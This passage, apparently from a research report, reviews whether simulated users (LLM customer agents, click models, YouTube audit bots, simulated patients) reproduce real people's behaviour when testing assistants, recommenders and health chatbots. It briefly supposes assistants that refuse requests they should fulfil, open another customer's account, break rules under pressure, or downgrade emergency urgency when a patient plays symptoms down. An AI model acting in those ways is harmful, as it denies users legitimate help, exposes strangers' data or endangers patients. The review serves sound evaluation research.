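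There is less evidence for simulated recommender users. Zhang and Balog's 2020 study compared three existing film recommenders and found that measurements with simulated users correlated strongly with human assessments. This is encouraging, but with only three systems, a random ranking would match the human one exactly one time in six.

Simulations of long-term effects, such as whether recommendations narrow people's tastes, are harder to validate than comparisons of two systems. A log from one recommender can't show how the same people's tastes would have developed with another. A direct check would require assigning people to different recommenders and following them for months.

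In 2021, Amy Winecoff and colleagues argued that simulation studies of recommenders are much like experiments and should meet the same standards. They said the studies differ so much in design, and often describe their methods so poorly, that the results are hard to interpret, apply elsewhere or repeat. For example, a study might assume a value for how much each film changes a viewer's taste. If two teams reach opposite findings, readers can't tell whether they really disagree about recommenders unless both teams report the value they used and test others.

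### What a log leaves out

Logs are an imperfect record of what people want, because what people click on depends on what the old system showed them. Suppose a film service has 10,000 films and has shown a customer 200 of them. A new recommender suggests 20 films, only four of which the service has shown the customer before. Counting the other 16 as failures penalizes the new recommender for differing from the old one, while ignoring them leaves only four films to compare.

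A simulated user fitted to the same log has the same gap. It can only guess how the customer would react to the other 9,800 films, based on reactions to films the old recommender had chosen.

A log also reflects habits that people formed with the old system. If an engine handles long questions badly, its regular users learn to type two or three words, and a simulated searcher that copies them will never try the long questions that a new engine might answer well.

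Click models can correct for the effect of position, but Breuer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not remove the influence of Trip's ranking method, which they did not know. They recommend collecting clicks while several engines are in use, so that more documents could be seen.

Kamps, Koolen and Trotman (2009), in *Comparative Analysis of Clicks and Judgments for IR Evaluation*, measured how much the choice of reference can matter. They ranked 163 sets of results from a Wikipedia search contest in three ways: by assessors' judgments, by clicks recorded at a New Zealand high school, and by clicks from Microsoft's MSN search engine.

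The tau between the judgments and the school's clicks was 0.36, and between the judgments and the MSN clicks it was 0.30. The judgments and each set of clicks therefore agreed on the order of roughly two-thirds of the pairs of entries, when guessing would give half. The best entry according to the school's clicks was only 45th according to the assessors. The two sets of clicks agreed much more closely, with a tau of 0.78. Some of the disagreement with the assessors may arise because they judged topics that researchers had written, while the clicks came from ordinary queries.

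But Kamps and colleagues also found a bias in the clicks. The assessors found an average of 69 relevant pages per topic, whereas the MSN data had barely more than one clicked page per query. A word from the query appeared in the title of the clicked page 95% of the time, compared with 6% for pages that the assessors judged relevant. Search engines tend to put the Wikipedia article with the matching title near the top and show few other Wikipedia pages, so people had little chance to click on the others. A simulated searcher that reproduced these clicks perfectly would favour any engine that matches titles.

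Small services also record few clicks. *OpenSearch* (Jagerman, Balog and de Rijke, 2018) describes a contest in which research teams tested their ranking methods on the live users of two academic search engines. In one six-week round, the social science engine SSOAR showed test results about 20,000 times and recorded 210 clicks. One query arrived every five minutes all day, almost certainly from a bot, but the organisers couldn't simply delete it because people often typed it too. None of the methods the organisers tested for significance was clearly better or worse than the site's own. On the computer science engine CiteSeerX, reaching significance at the same rate would have taken at least six months.

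Users of CiteSeerX never clicked below the tenth result, whereas users of SSOAR clicked as far down as the 80th. A click model fitted to one site would therefore predict clicks poorly on the other, although both serve people looking for academic papers.

### Choosing between two engines

A library choosing between two search engines could reasonably use a simulated searcher if the engines rank documents in clearly different ways. It would need relevance judgments for typical searches, or a few dozen logged sessions for each of its most common queries. Before relying on the result, its staff should check that the simulated searcher puts engines of known quality in the right order when tested on the library's own documents.

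The simulated searcher might show which of two versions of the same engine is better than the current one, but the library should test on real users when the versions perform similarly or when the new engine returns many documents that the old one never showed. The result would also apply mainly to common searches. Breuer and colleagues used Trip's 50 most frequent queries because they needed at least 100 sessions for each, and rare queries have too few.

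## How closely do LLM user agents match people?

Researchers can test how realistic an LLM user agent is by giving its brief to a person and comparing the two conversations. Two groups have done this with τ-bench, the benchmark that includes Mei Davis. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Xuhui Zhou and colleagues found that an assistant usually completed more tasks with simulated customers than with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Preethi Seshadri and colleagues found the opposite on the hardest tasks.

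### The same customers, played by people

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through a website for paid research participants. Each read a customer's brief, chatted with an assistant built on GPT-5.2 and filled in a survey. Three separate groups covered all 165 of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same assistant.

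The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It completed more with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, and as many as 77.8% with one of them. It failed 22.2% of the tasks with that model and 36.4% with people, so a company relying on that simulation would expect about six failures for every ten that people ran into.

Zhou and colleagues also built an index, from 0 to 100, of how closely a simulated user resembles people. Much of it compares how often the two do the same thing. If M is the model's rate and H is people's, the score is

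100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite word such as "please", compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of about 48. The index averages scores like this in each of four areas of behaviour. It then gives equal weight to those four averages and two other scores, one for calibration error and one for how closely the model's survey answers match people's. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

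The largest gap was in writing style. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the assistant asked for a name and ZIP code, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273". Overall, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

Simulated customers also give too much information too early. Zhou and colleagues contrast a real customer who asks for help with a return "under Sarah" with a simulated one who supplies a full name, email address, order number and date. The assistant then has little left to ask. GPT-4o finished the air purifier task in three turns, while the person took eight.

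A third difference is how much doubt the agents express. A person who wanted to swap a luggage set for a red one asked, "Is that even possible?" In the same task, GPT-4o wrote that it might be cursed with bad luck and was crossing its fingers. It hedged in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people. UserLM, which Naous and colleagues trained on real users' messages, expressed too much certainty instead, using words of certainty in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people.

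Finally, people and models react differently when something goes wrong. In an airline task, a person who saw the wrong booking replied "Wrong reservation" twice. As the simulated user, GPT-4o gave a booking number for a trip from New York to Chicago, but the assistant replied that the booking was between Seattle and Dallas. GPT-4o apologised and told the assistant to add three bags to that booking anyway.

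The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the differences, and the rates come from lists of words and patterns. The measure of reactions to errors covers every message, even those where nothing had gone wrong, so it partly measures tone. Still, the differences fit the higher success rates, since a patient customer who supplies every detail is easier to serve. Zhou and colleagues call the result an "easy mode" for assistants.

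### More capable models are not reliably better users

Among OpenAI's models, the more capable ones tended to resemble people more closely, but this was not true of other companies' models. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, scored 61.8, slightly above Claude Opus 4 at 59.2. The strongest models of late 2026 came out after the study and may do better, but its results give little reason to assume so.

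One likely reason is that more training as an assistant does not make a model write more like a customer. A more capable model may also follow its instructions more exactly than a person would.

Training models to imitate people did not solve the problem either. Four such models scored between 46.9 and 67.2. One of them, UserLM, scored 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. The assistant completed fewer tasks with these four models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, so the lower completion rate does not necessarily mean that the models behave more like people.

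Zhou and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with better instructions. On 50 tasks, they used a persona prompt to instruct GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Usual prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with polite words | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
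| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error | | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Similarity index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The model became less polite and held back more information, as intended. But it had already expressed about as much uncertainty as people did, so prompting it for more made it express twice as much as they did. It also showed less emotion, despite being prompted to show frustration. Its score for reacting to errors fell from 73.6 to 50.1. That fall and the worse calibration explain most of the drop in the index.

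Zhou and colleagues call this a small initial experiment, and the fall may be partly noise. Emotion appears in only about one message in a hundred, so a few messages can change that part of the score a lot. The experiment does show a basic difficulty with prompts, since an instruction to "show frustration" doesn't specify how often to show it.

### Which people?

Seshadri and colleagues wanted to know whether a simulated customer represents some people better than others. They first ran τ-bench's 115 shop tasks with different models playing the customer and GPT-4o always playing the assistant. The assistant completed 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was. A developer could therefore report a gain of nearly nine points by changing only the simulated customer. Part of the difference may arise because the newer model had seen the tasks in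 training.

The comparison with people used 18 shop tasks, three at each success rate of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. These rates came from five earlier runs of each task with GPT-4o as both customer and assistant. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four of the 18 tasks, again with GPT-4o as the assistant.

The American participants were either white speakers of Standard American English (SAE) or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The assistant completed 50.6% of tasks with SAE speakers and 39.4% with AAVE speakers. The calibration error across the six levels of difficulty was 11.7 points for SAE speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% for SAE speakers and 33.4% for AAVE speakers, although the second figure comes from only 22 people.

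The difference between the two groups remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Because race and dialect coincided completely in the sample, the study can't show whether race, dialect or something else was responsible. The assistant took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% of those with the other group and 32.2% of those with simulated customers.

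In the other three countries, where all participants were under 35, success rates ranged from 43.5% to 46.2% and did not differ significantly. Calibration errors there ranged from 15.6 to 18.9 points, compared with 13.0 for Standard American English speakers of the same age.

Prompts had mixed effects here too. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to limit its polite words, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer an Indian name and home city improved the match with Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and home city worsened the match with Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

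### Inflated overall, too low on the hardest tasks

GPT-4o succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on the tasks it had failed all five times with a simulated customer. It succeeded with 39.0% on the tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated customers underestimate the assistant's performance on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones, but Zhou and colleagues found mostly overestimation.

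Much of this disagreement comes from how Seshadri and colleagues defined difficulty. They counted a task as one of the hardest only if every simulated run failed, and as one of the easiest only if every run succeeded. People could therefore do no worse than the simulation on the hardest tasks and no better on the easiest. Each task also had only five runs. An assistant that would succeed on a task 31% of the time would still fail five times in a row about 16% of the time, so some of the "hardest" tasks may have been easier than they appeared. Running the chosen tasks again with simulated customers would have shown how much of the gap reflected a real difference between simulated customers and people.

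The overall averages agree better. The simulated success rate was 50.0%, because the researchers chose equal numbers of tasks at each level. The rate with American participants was 45.2%, so the simulation inflated success by about five points. Zhou and colleagues found inflation of as much as 14 points, but with a different assistant, more tasks and other models as customers. For speakers of Standard American English, the real and simulated averages were almost identical, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated score would probably leave many of them wrong.

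### Learning from real conversations

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes each user separately instead of using one prompt for everybody. The researchers collected 909 conversations in which 107 people solved a maths problem or wrote a document with one of nine assistants and then rated the assistant. GPT-4o then took the person's place and, in a separate role, rated the assistant.

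Without a profile, the simulated maths student wrote about 90 words per message, compared with 16 for people. A profile of the person's habits reduced this to 24 and made the ratings agree better with people's. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. Even when the rater scored people's own conversations, the correlation was only 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for documents, so the simulated maths student came fairly close to the best possible result.

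However, GPT-4o wrote each profile from the conversation that the simulated user was supposed to reproduce, which most evaluators would not have. Some versions also included which concepts the student had understood. The study therefore shows that a model can imitate a user whose behaviour has already been recorded, but it is weaker evidence that a model can predict how a new user would behave. In the document task, people also gave similar ratings to every assistant except the two weakest, so a simulated user could score well largely by recognising those two.

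Dou and colleagues found that the more a profile contained, the less reliably the model followed the person's interaction style. This may help explain why Zhou and colleagues' persona prompt, which listed many behaviours, worked poorly.

An evaluator also needs to know how a simulated user will react to an assistant unlike any in the recordings. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes. In about a fifth of the shopping tasks, participants used an assistant deliberately made confusing and bad at searching. Participants reported more than twice as much frustration with this assistant.

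The researchers built three kinds of simulated shopper. One had only a written prompt, another saw three similar real conversations before each message, and the third was a model trained on the real conversations. The second and third learned only from conversations with the good assistant. When they then talked to the bad one, both became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people did. The shopper with only a prompt mostly failed to adapt and stayed unnaturally polite and patient, according to a Google blog post about the study, Meshi and Goldman's *ConvApparel* (2026).

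All three were still easy to distinguish from real users. A classifier told real conversations from simulated ones with 99% accuracy, and a simple program using single words and word pairs reached 92%. For safety testing, how simulated users react to a bad assistant probably matters more than how they word their messages, because the tests are meant to find assistants that behave badly. But Meshi and colleagues tried only one kind of bad assistant, which was unhelpful rather than dangerous.

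In the same study, a language model that read the transcripts estimated each person's frustration poorly, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.17 against the person's own report. Human readers did no better, at 0.12, so graders may not be able to tell from a transcript that a user has become distressed.

### Shoppers and film fans

Simulated shoppers can match people's decisions about whether to buy without matching their actions or choice of product. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and then built a "digital twin" of each person from their background and preferences. The twins matched people's decisions about whether to buy with an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect. But the similarity between the person's and the twin's sequences of actions was below 0.2, and they chose the same product in only about 2%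 of cases. The 2% figure is weaker evidence against the twins than it seems, since a large shop sells many near-identical products and people might not repeat their own choices either.

Those participants were shopping because researchers had asked them to. Seshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Lu and colleagues used records of real online shopping sessions and also found large differences between the steps people took and those a model took. Reaching the same outcome as a person is therefore weak evidence that a simulated user would meet the same problems along the way.

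Models also express narrower and kinder tastes than people. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation* (Yoon, He and colleagues, 2024) compared older OpenAI models with people who discuss, rate and review films. The films people mentioned on Reddit were as varied as if they had been chosen evenly from about 3,400. When GPT-4 was given only a person's title and surname to impersonate, its films were as varied as if they had been chosen evenly from about 27. Giving it a film that a real person had mentioned as a starting point raised this to about 720. People made specific requests, such as "Movies about alcoholism" or "Rock climbing movies", while GPT-3.5 wrote vaguer ones, such as "Need movie recs!!"

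One model gave a positive opinion of every well-known film the researchers asked about. When Yoon and colleagues told each simulated user how picky to be, choosing the level at random, the correlation between GPT-4's opinions of well-known films and real ratings rose from 0.24 to 0.75. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) still reports a positive bias, with simulated users accepting most film recommendations while real users reject nearly half.

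Many tests of conversational recommenders give the simulated user a target film and count how often the recommender finds it. Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024) found in *How Reliable is Your Simulator?* that the target sometimes appeared in the conversation history or in the simulated user's replies, so a recommender could score well by repeating the title. *Stop Playing the Guessing Game!* (2025) proposes simulated users who have no target and discover what they like during the conversation.

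A safety test could go wrong in the same way. In the building-permit scenario that Jia and colleagues used, the assistant has to find out for itself that the fire inspection needs repeating. If the user's brief mentioned this and the model playing the user revealed it, the test would no longer show whether the assistant checks the records.

### People following a script

The people in both τ-bench studies were also playing customers. None of them owned a faulty air purifier or would lose money if the return failed, so they may have been calmer than real customers. They could also misread their instructions, whereas real customers usually know what they want.

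τ-bench accepts only one outcome per task. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of the simulated ones. Some of these failures probably came from mistakes that real customers make, such as forgetting part of a request. Others may have come from departures from the script that a real shop would not regard as failures.

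Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study considered 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures successful. The success rates of 63.6% and 45.2% may therefore be lower than real customers would experience. If so, simulated customers inflate success by less than the studies suggest.

The way Zhou and colleagues filtered their conversations could have the opposite effect. They used GPT-5 to discard those in which the participant had played the role badly or answered the survey carelessly. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject blunt or muddled people, the remaining participants were easier to serve than the public.

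Neither study measured safety, and an assistant can pass τ-bench even if it reveals a stranger's address. An assistant can also fail a task without harming anyone, by refusing a request it should have fulfilled. A 14-point difference in task success therefore does not show how much simulated users distort the rate of safety failures, or even in which direction.

### Errors that hide harm and errors that invent it

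These differences in behaviour suggest some of what a safety test might miss. If every simulated customer gives a full name, email address and order number, the test won't reveal whether an assistant asked about "a return under Sarah" would guess which Sarah and open another customer's account. An assistant that breaks the rules when a customer gets angry will look safe if every simulated customer stays polite. An assistant that misunderstands one dialect may refund the wrong order or misread a description of symptoms, but simulated users who all write standard English won't reveal this.

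Simulated users that are too easily satisfied can also hide harm by giving fewer low ratings, because an evaluator who looks for problems only in low-rated conversations would have fewer to read. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, GPT-5.1 rated the assistant's overall performance higher than people did by 18% of the scale.

Other errors could create failures that people would rarely cause. GPT-4o, playing a customer, told the airline's assistant to add bags to a booking that did not match the trip it had asked about. A person might have objected to the booking. A grader could count the unwanted bags as harm done by the assistant. If a simulated customer hedges constantly where a real one would write "yes", the assistant could appear to act without permission. A simulated customer that starts writing as the customer service agent could confuse the assistant and lead it to make many kinds of mistakes.

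The same trait in a simulated user can both create failures that real users wouldn't cause and hide ones that they would. A simulated customer who accepts every mistake lets the assistant do more damage than it otherwise would, but the test doesn't show how the assistant behaves when someone complains. Invented failures are easier to deal with because reviewers can check them in the transcript, while a hidden failure never appears there.

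## Do simulated users find the harms that real users meet?

To learn how often simulated users produce false alarms or miss real harms, researchers need cases in which they have also observed real people, and there are few of these. YouTube's recommender is the best studied, followed by medical advice from language models. There is much less evidence on people in mental distress.

### How audit bots work

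An audit bot, or sock puppet, is a scripted account that researchers run on a live platform to find out what the platform shows people. YouTube doesn't let outsiders inspect its recommender, so researchers study it by having a bot watch videos of a certain kind and recording what YouTube then recommends.

*Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 bots to test the common fear that YouTube leads people to ever more extreme videos. Each bot had one of five political leanings, from very left to very right. It watched 100 randomly chosen videos that matched its leaning, for 30 seconds each, and the researchers recorded its homepage. The bot then opened another political video and followed the "up next" recommendations for up to 20 videos.

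The researchers estimated each video's politics from the Twitter users who had shared it. They counted how many well-known left-wing accounts (L) and right-wing accounts (R) those users followed, and computed

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

A video has a slant of 0.5 if the people sharing it follow 15 of the right-wing accounts and 5 of the left-wing ones. A slant near 1 or −1 means that a video's audience is one-sided, not necessarily that its content is extreme. For a more direct measure, the researchers also used lists of 4,150 channels that earlier studies had classified as conspiratorial, white-nationalist or otherwise problematic.

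YouTube tailored its homepage to what the bots had watched. The first video was very right-wing for 65.5% of the very-right bots and very left-wing for 58.0% of the very-left ones. But following the recommendations hardly changed the slant, which went from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very-right bots and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left ones. The share of recommendations from problematic channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then fell somewhat.

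Even so, 36.1% of the bots came across at least one problematic channel. Both figures can be true because a small chance at each recommendation adds up over a long trail. If each of 20 recommendations has a 2% chance of being problematic, the chance of at least one is about 33%. The same audit can therefore sound reassuring or alarming, depending on which figure a headline uses.

In their 2022 preprint about the 100,000 bots, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues wrote that YouTube directed users to "increasingly radical content". They softened this conclusion in the published paper, which reports the growing share of problematic channels but no meaningful increase in ideological extremity.

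Auditors also disagree about which side YouTube favours. Haroon and colleagues thought their results suggested a right-wing bias, whereas another audit, with 360 bots, is titled *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*. The 360 bots each had a new Google account, while Haroon's 100,000 were not logged in, and this difference might matter.

Platforms can also treat bots differently from people. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, researchers were able to run each bot for a week with a faked location. But *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that TikTok banned bots in Italy so quickly that the researchers couldn't run their audit there. When they requested the data TikTok held on their other bots, the viewing history was nearly complete, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. If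 the recommender never received those likes, the audit tested a more passive user than the researchers had designed.

### What people actually watched

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) observed real viewers instead. In the second half of 2020, 1,181 Americans installed a browser extension that recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations YouTube showed them, for a median of 133 days. The researchers looked for "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised, and "extremist" channels, which include those of white supremacists.

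Only 15% of participants watched any video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched any from an extremist channel. Chen and colleagues counted rabbit holes by starting with every time someone followed a recommendation to one of these videos, then adding conditions one at a time.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
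| It took the viewer to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer didn't subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer didn't subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

About 3% of people fell into a rabbit hole in about four months, while 36% of the bots reached a problematic channel within 20 videos. The figures are not directly comparable, because the studies used different lists of channels and the bots had just watched 100 political videos in a row. Still, someone who had read only the bot study would probably have expected many more than 3% of people to fall into a rabbit hole.

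Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. The people who watched these channels mostly sought them out. Subscribers to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7% of views of extremist videos, and about half of all views came through links from outside YouTube. An audit bot that starts on YouTube and has no subscriptions would miss both routes.

Chen and colleagues call their count a lower bound. They also collected their data after YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 to promote borderline content less, so some of the subscribers may have found these channels through recommendations before the change.

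### Bots that replay real histories

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined observation of real users with bots. Observation alone can't show what people would have watched without recommendations, and using bots that follow every recommendation leaves out what a person would have chosen. The study selected 125 viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos.

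For each history, four logged-in bots watched the person's first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three each followed a rule, with one always taking the top "up next" recommendation, another picking at random from the sidebar, and the third picking at random from the homepage. The researchers took the average partisanship of the videos watched by the bot that copied the person, then subtracted the average for a rule-following bot. If the person's videos averaged 0.20 and the "up next" bot's averaged 0.12, they would attribute the difference of 0.08 to the person's preferences.

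The bots that followed recommendations generally ended up with less partisan videos than the person had watched. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist's videos, and their sidebar recommendations became indistinguishable from a centrist's after about 30 videos. The homepage took longer and still showed a few far-right videos after 90.

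This is a better design than a bot with an invented history, but it may count some of the recommender's influence as the person's own preference, because the person's real viewing may have included videos that YouTube recommended at the time. The bots also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. Hosseinmardi and colleagues doubt that this changed the results much but can't rule it out.

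### The amplification paradox

In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) showed that a recommender can offer extreme videos to bots but rarely lead people to watch them if people ignore most of what they don't like.

The study simulated 600 users and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. Each video had a utility for each user, which measured how much that user would like it, and the extreme topics appealed strongly to only a few users. The recommender offered each user 20 videos that similar users had watched. In one simulation, a new user picked from the list at random, much as an audit bot accepts whatever is recommended. In the other, the chance of picking a video was proportional to its utility.

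Simulated users who picked at random saw more and more extreme videos wherever they started. For those who started with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. Simulated users who followed their preferences never watched more extreme content, on average, than they would have by choosing freely from the whole catalogue.

Suppose three of a centrist's 20 recommended videos are extreme, and the centrist is ten times as likely to pick any given one of the other 17 as any given extreme one. A bot choosing at random from the same list would pick an extreme video 15% of the time, while the centrist would pick one 1.7% of the time (3/173). If the list kept the same mix for 20 rounds, the bot would have a 96% chance of watching at least one extreme video, and the centrist about a 30% chance. In practice the gap would tend to widen, because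 the recommender would adjust to each choice.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an existence proof. It shows that the two sets of findings can both be true, not that YouTube works this way. They tried only one set of parameters. The users' tastes in the model are also fixed, so it can't represent someone who gradually comes to like extreme videos, which is what critics of YouTube worry about most. The model also isn't entirely independent support for the counterfactual bots, since Horta Ribeiro and West helped write both papers.

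### Does rare exposure matter?

Auditors can reasonably reply that the next video can play without the viewer choosing it. Haroon and colleagues make this point, while acknowledging that their bots show what would happen if users followed the recommendations. Their bots also reached problematic channels that were not used to train them. Even if most people would click away, those most likely to keep watching may be the most easily harmed. Chen and colleagues agree that low rates can still mean harm on a platform as large as YouTube. It has more than 250 million users in the United States, and 3% of them would be more than 7.5 million people.

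Exposure does not necessarily cause harm, however. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. In three of them, participants chose up to five videos on gun control or the minimum wage. Some got lists in which three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just seen, and others got two from each side. The slanted lists changed what people watched but had no detectable polarising effect on their opinions. In the fourth experiment, participants watched assigned sequences that either became more extreme or didn't, and their attitudes also changed very little.

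Liu and colleagues caution that a session of 15 to 30 minutes can't reveal the effects of years of viewing, or effects on a small group of vulnerable people. Those are the effects the auditors have in mind, so the disagreement is partly unresolved. Even so, a bot audit is weak evidence of what happens to people who use YouTube, although it is good evidence of what the site makes available.

One way to improve the bots is to let them choose their own actions. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) does this by replacing the fixed script with a language model. It also separates the user's attributes from their behaviour so that researchers can vary one at a time. Using a language model only helps if it chooses as a person would, and the models that Yoon and colleagues tested as film fans had much narrower and kinder tastes than real fans.

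### Medical advice: the patient who explains too well

The YouTube bots found a harm that few people met. Tests of medical advice tend to make the opposite error.

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran the most direct comparison. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants discussed the scenario with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024, while a control group could use any other source. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

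The researchers then had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition about 61% of the time. The drop from 95% shows that accuracy falls in conversation even when both sides are models, so the simulation was more informative than an exam. But a developer who relied on the simulation would have expected people to do nearly twice as well as they did.

The transcripts of the real conversations suggest why. People often left out important symptoms, and they didn't always include the right condition in their answer even when the model had mentioned it. A simulated patient given the whole scenario is less likely to make either omission.

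Missing symptoms can't be the whole explanation, though. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate trial in which participants didn't have to describe any symptoms. Each of 600 people in Germany read one of 27 cases, in words that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and treating the problem at home, then read advice that the researchers had already obtained for that case and chose again. Advice from Ada, a symptom-checking app, raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2% to 64.5%. ChatGPT's advice barely changed it, from 54.8% to 54.2%.

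ChatGPT may not have been much more accurate than the participants. The review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* reports studies in which language models averaged 58% to 70% accuracy on such decisions and laypeople averaged 47% to 62%. But when Kopka and colleagues interviewed 24 people as they used the two systems, some found the amount of information overwhelming.

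Doctors also ignore good advice. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians who consulted GPT-5.4 about cases left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their answers, and would have scored higher had they included them all. *But it sounded confident*, a study of about 100 people, concludes that chatbot designers can't rely on users to notice medical errors, or on disclaimers to protect them. An evaluator who grades only what the assistant wrote will miss both problems. Grading what the user decides to do would be better, but the simulated user would then have to misread and forget about as much as people do.

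The participants in these trials weren't ill either. Reiter (2026) notes in *AI in Healthcare* that most trials of harm from health chatbots use people pretending to be patients. Someone with real chest pain may describe it less clearly than someone playing a patient, or notice things a written scenario leaves out.

### Patients who are vague, or can't answer

*VeriSim* (2026) makes simulated patients communicate less clearly. With clear patients, Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, gave the right diagnosis as its first choice 58.0% of the time. With unclear ones, its accuracy fell to 33.5% and its conversations became 55% longer. A more capable model might cope better, but a test with only clear patients would not have revealed the problem. Human evaluators rated the simulated patients' realism 4.05 out of 5 on average. These ratings show that the conversations seemed plausible to the evaluators,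 but real patients may be unclear in different ways or to a different degree.

*SIM-UT* (2026) tested three health chatbots that real patients in India, South Africa and Kenya were already using on WhatsApp. Its simulated patients used languages and ways of communicating based on those of the chatbots' users. At first the chatbots correctly identified emergencies. But when the patient began to play down the symptoms, without giving any new medical information, the chatbots responded with less urgency. A cooperative simulated patient would have accepted the first warning and ended the conversation, so the evaluator would have recorded a success.

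Real people sometimes talk themselves out of going to hospital, so this failure is worth fixing however often it happens. The test doesn't measure how many of the chatbots' users would do this, or how many would go to hospital after the first warning.

Simulated patients can also make an assistant look more dangerous than it is. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that this figure comes from 64 responses to variants of four cases. Each "patient" was a single exam-style message that instructed the model to answer with a letter from A to D and ask no questions.

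Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the same four cases on six other models. The models underestimated the urgency 17% of the time in the exam format, and 50% of the time when a patient described the case in ordinary language and the models could answer freely. When the same patient message ended by asking for a single-letter answer, they underestimated the urgency 21% of the time.

The test ended too early to show whether the ordinary conversation is really the most dangerous of the three, as it first appears. Every free-text answer graded as a failure advised the patient to see a doctor the same day, which the graders counted as less than an emergency. In 60% of the free-text answers, the model also told the patient to seek more urgent care depending on something they should check or report. A real patient could have checked and replied, but the patient in this test had only a single message.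 The answers still weren't necessarily safe, because same-day care might be too late for someone with severe asthma.

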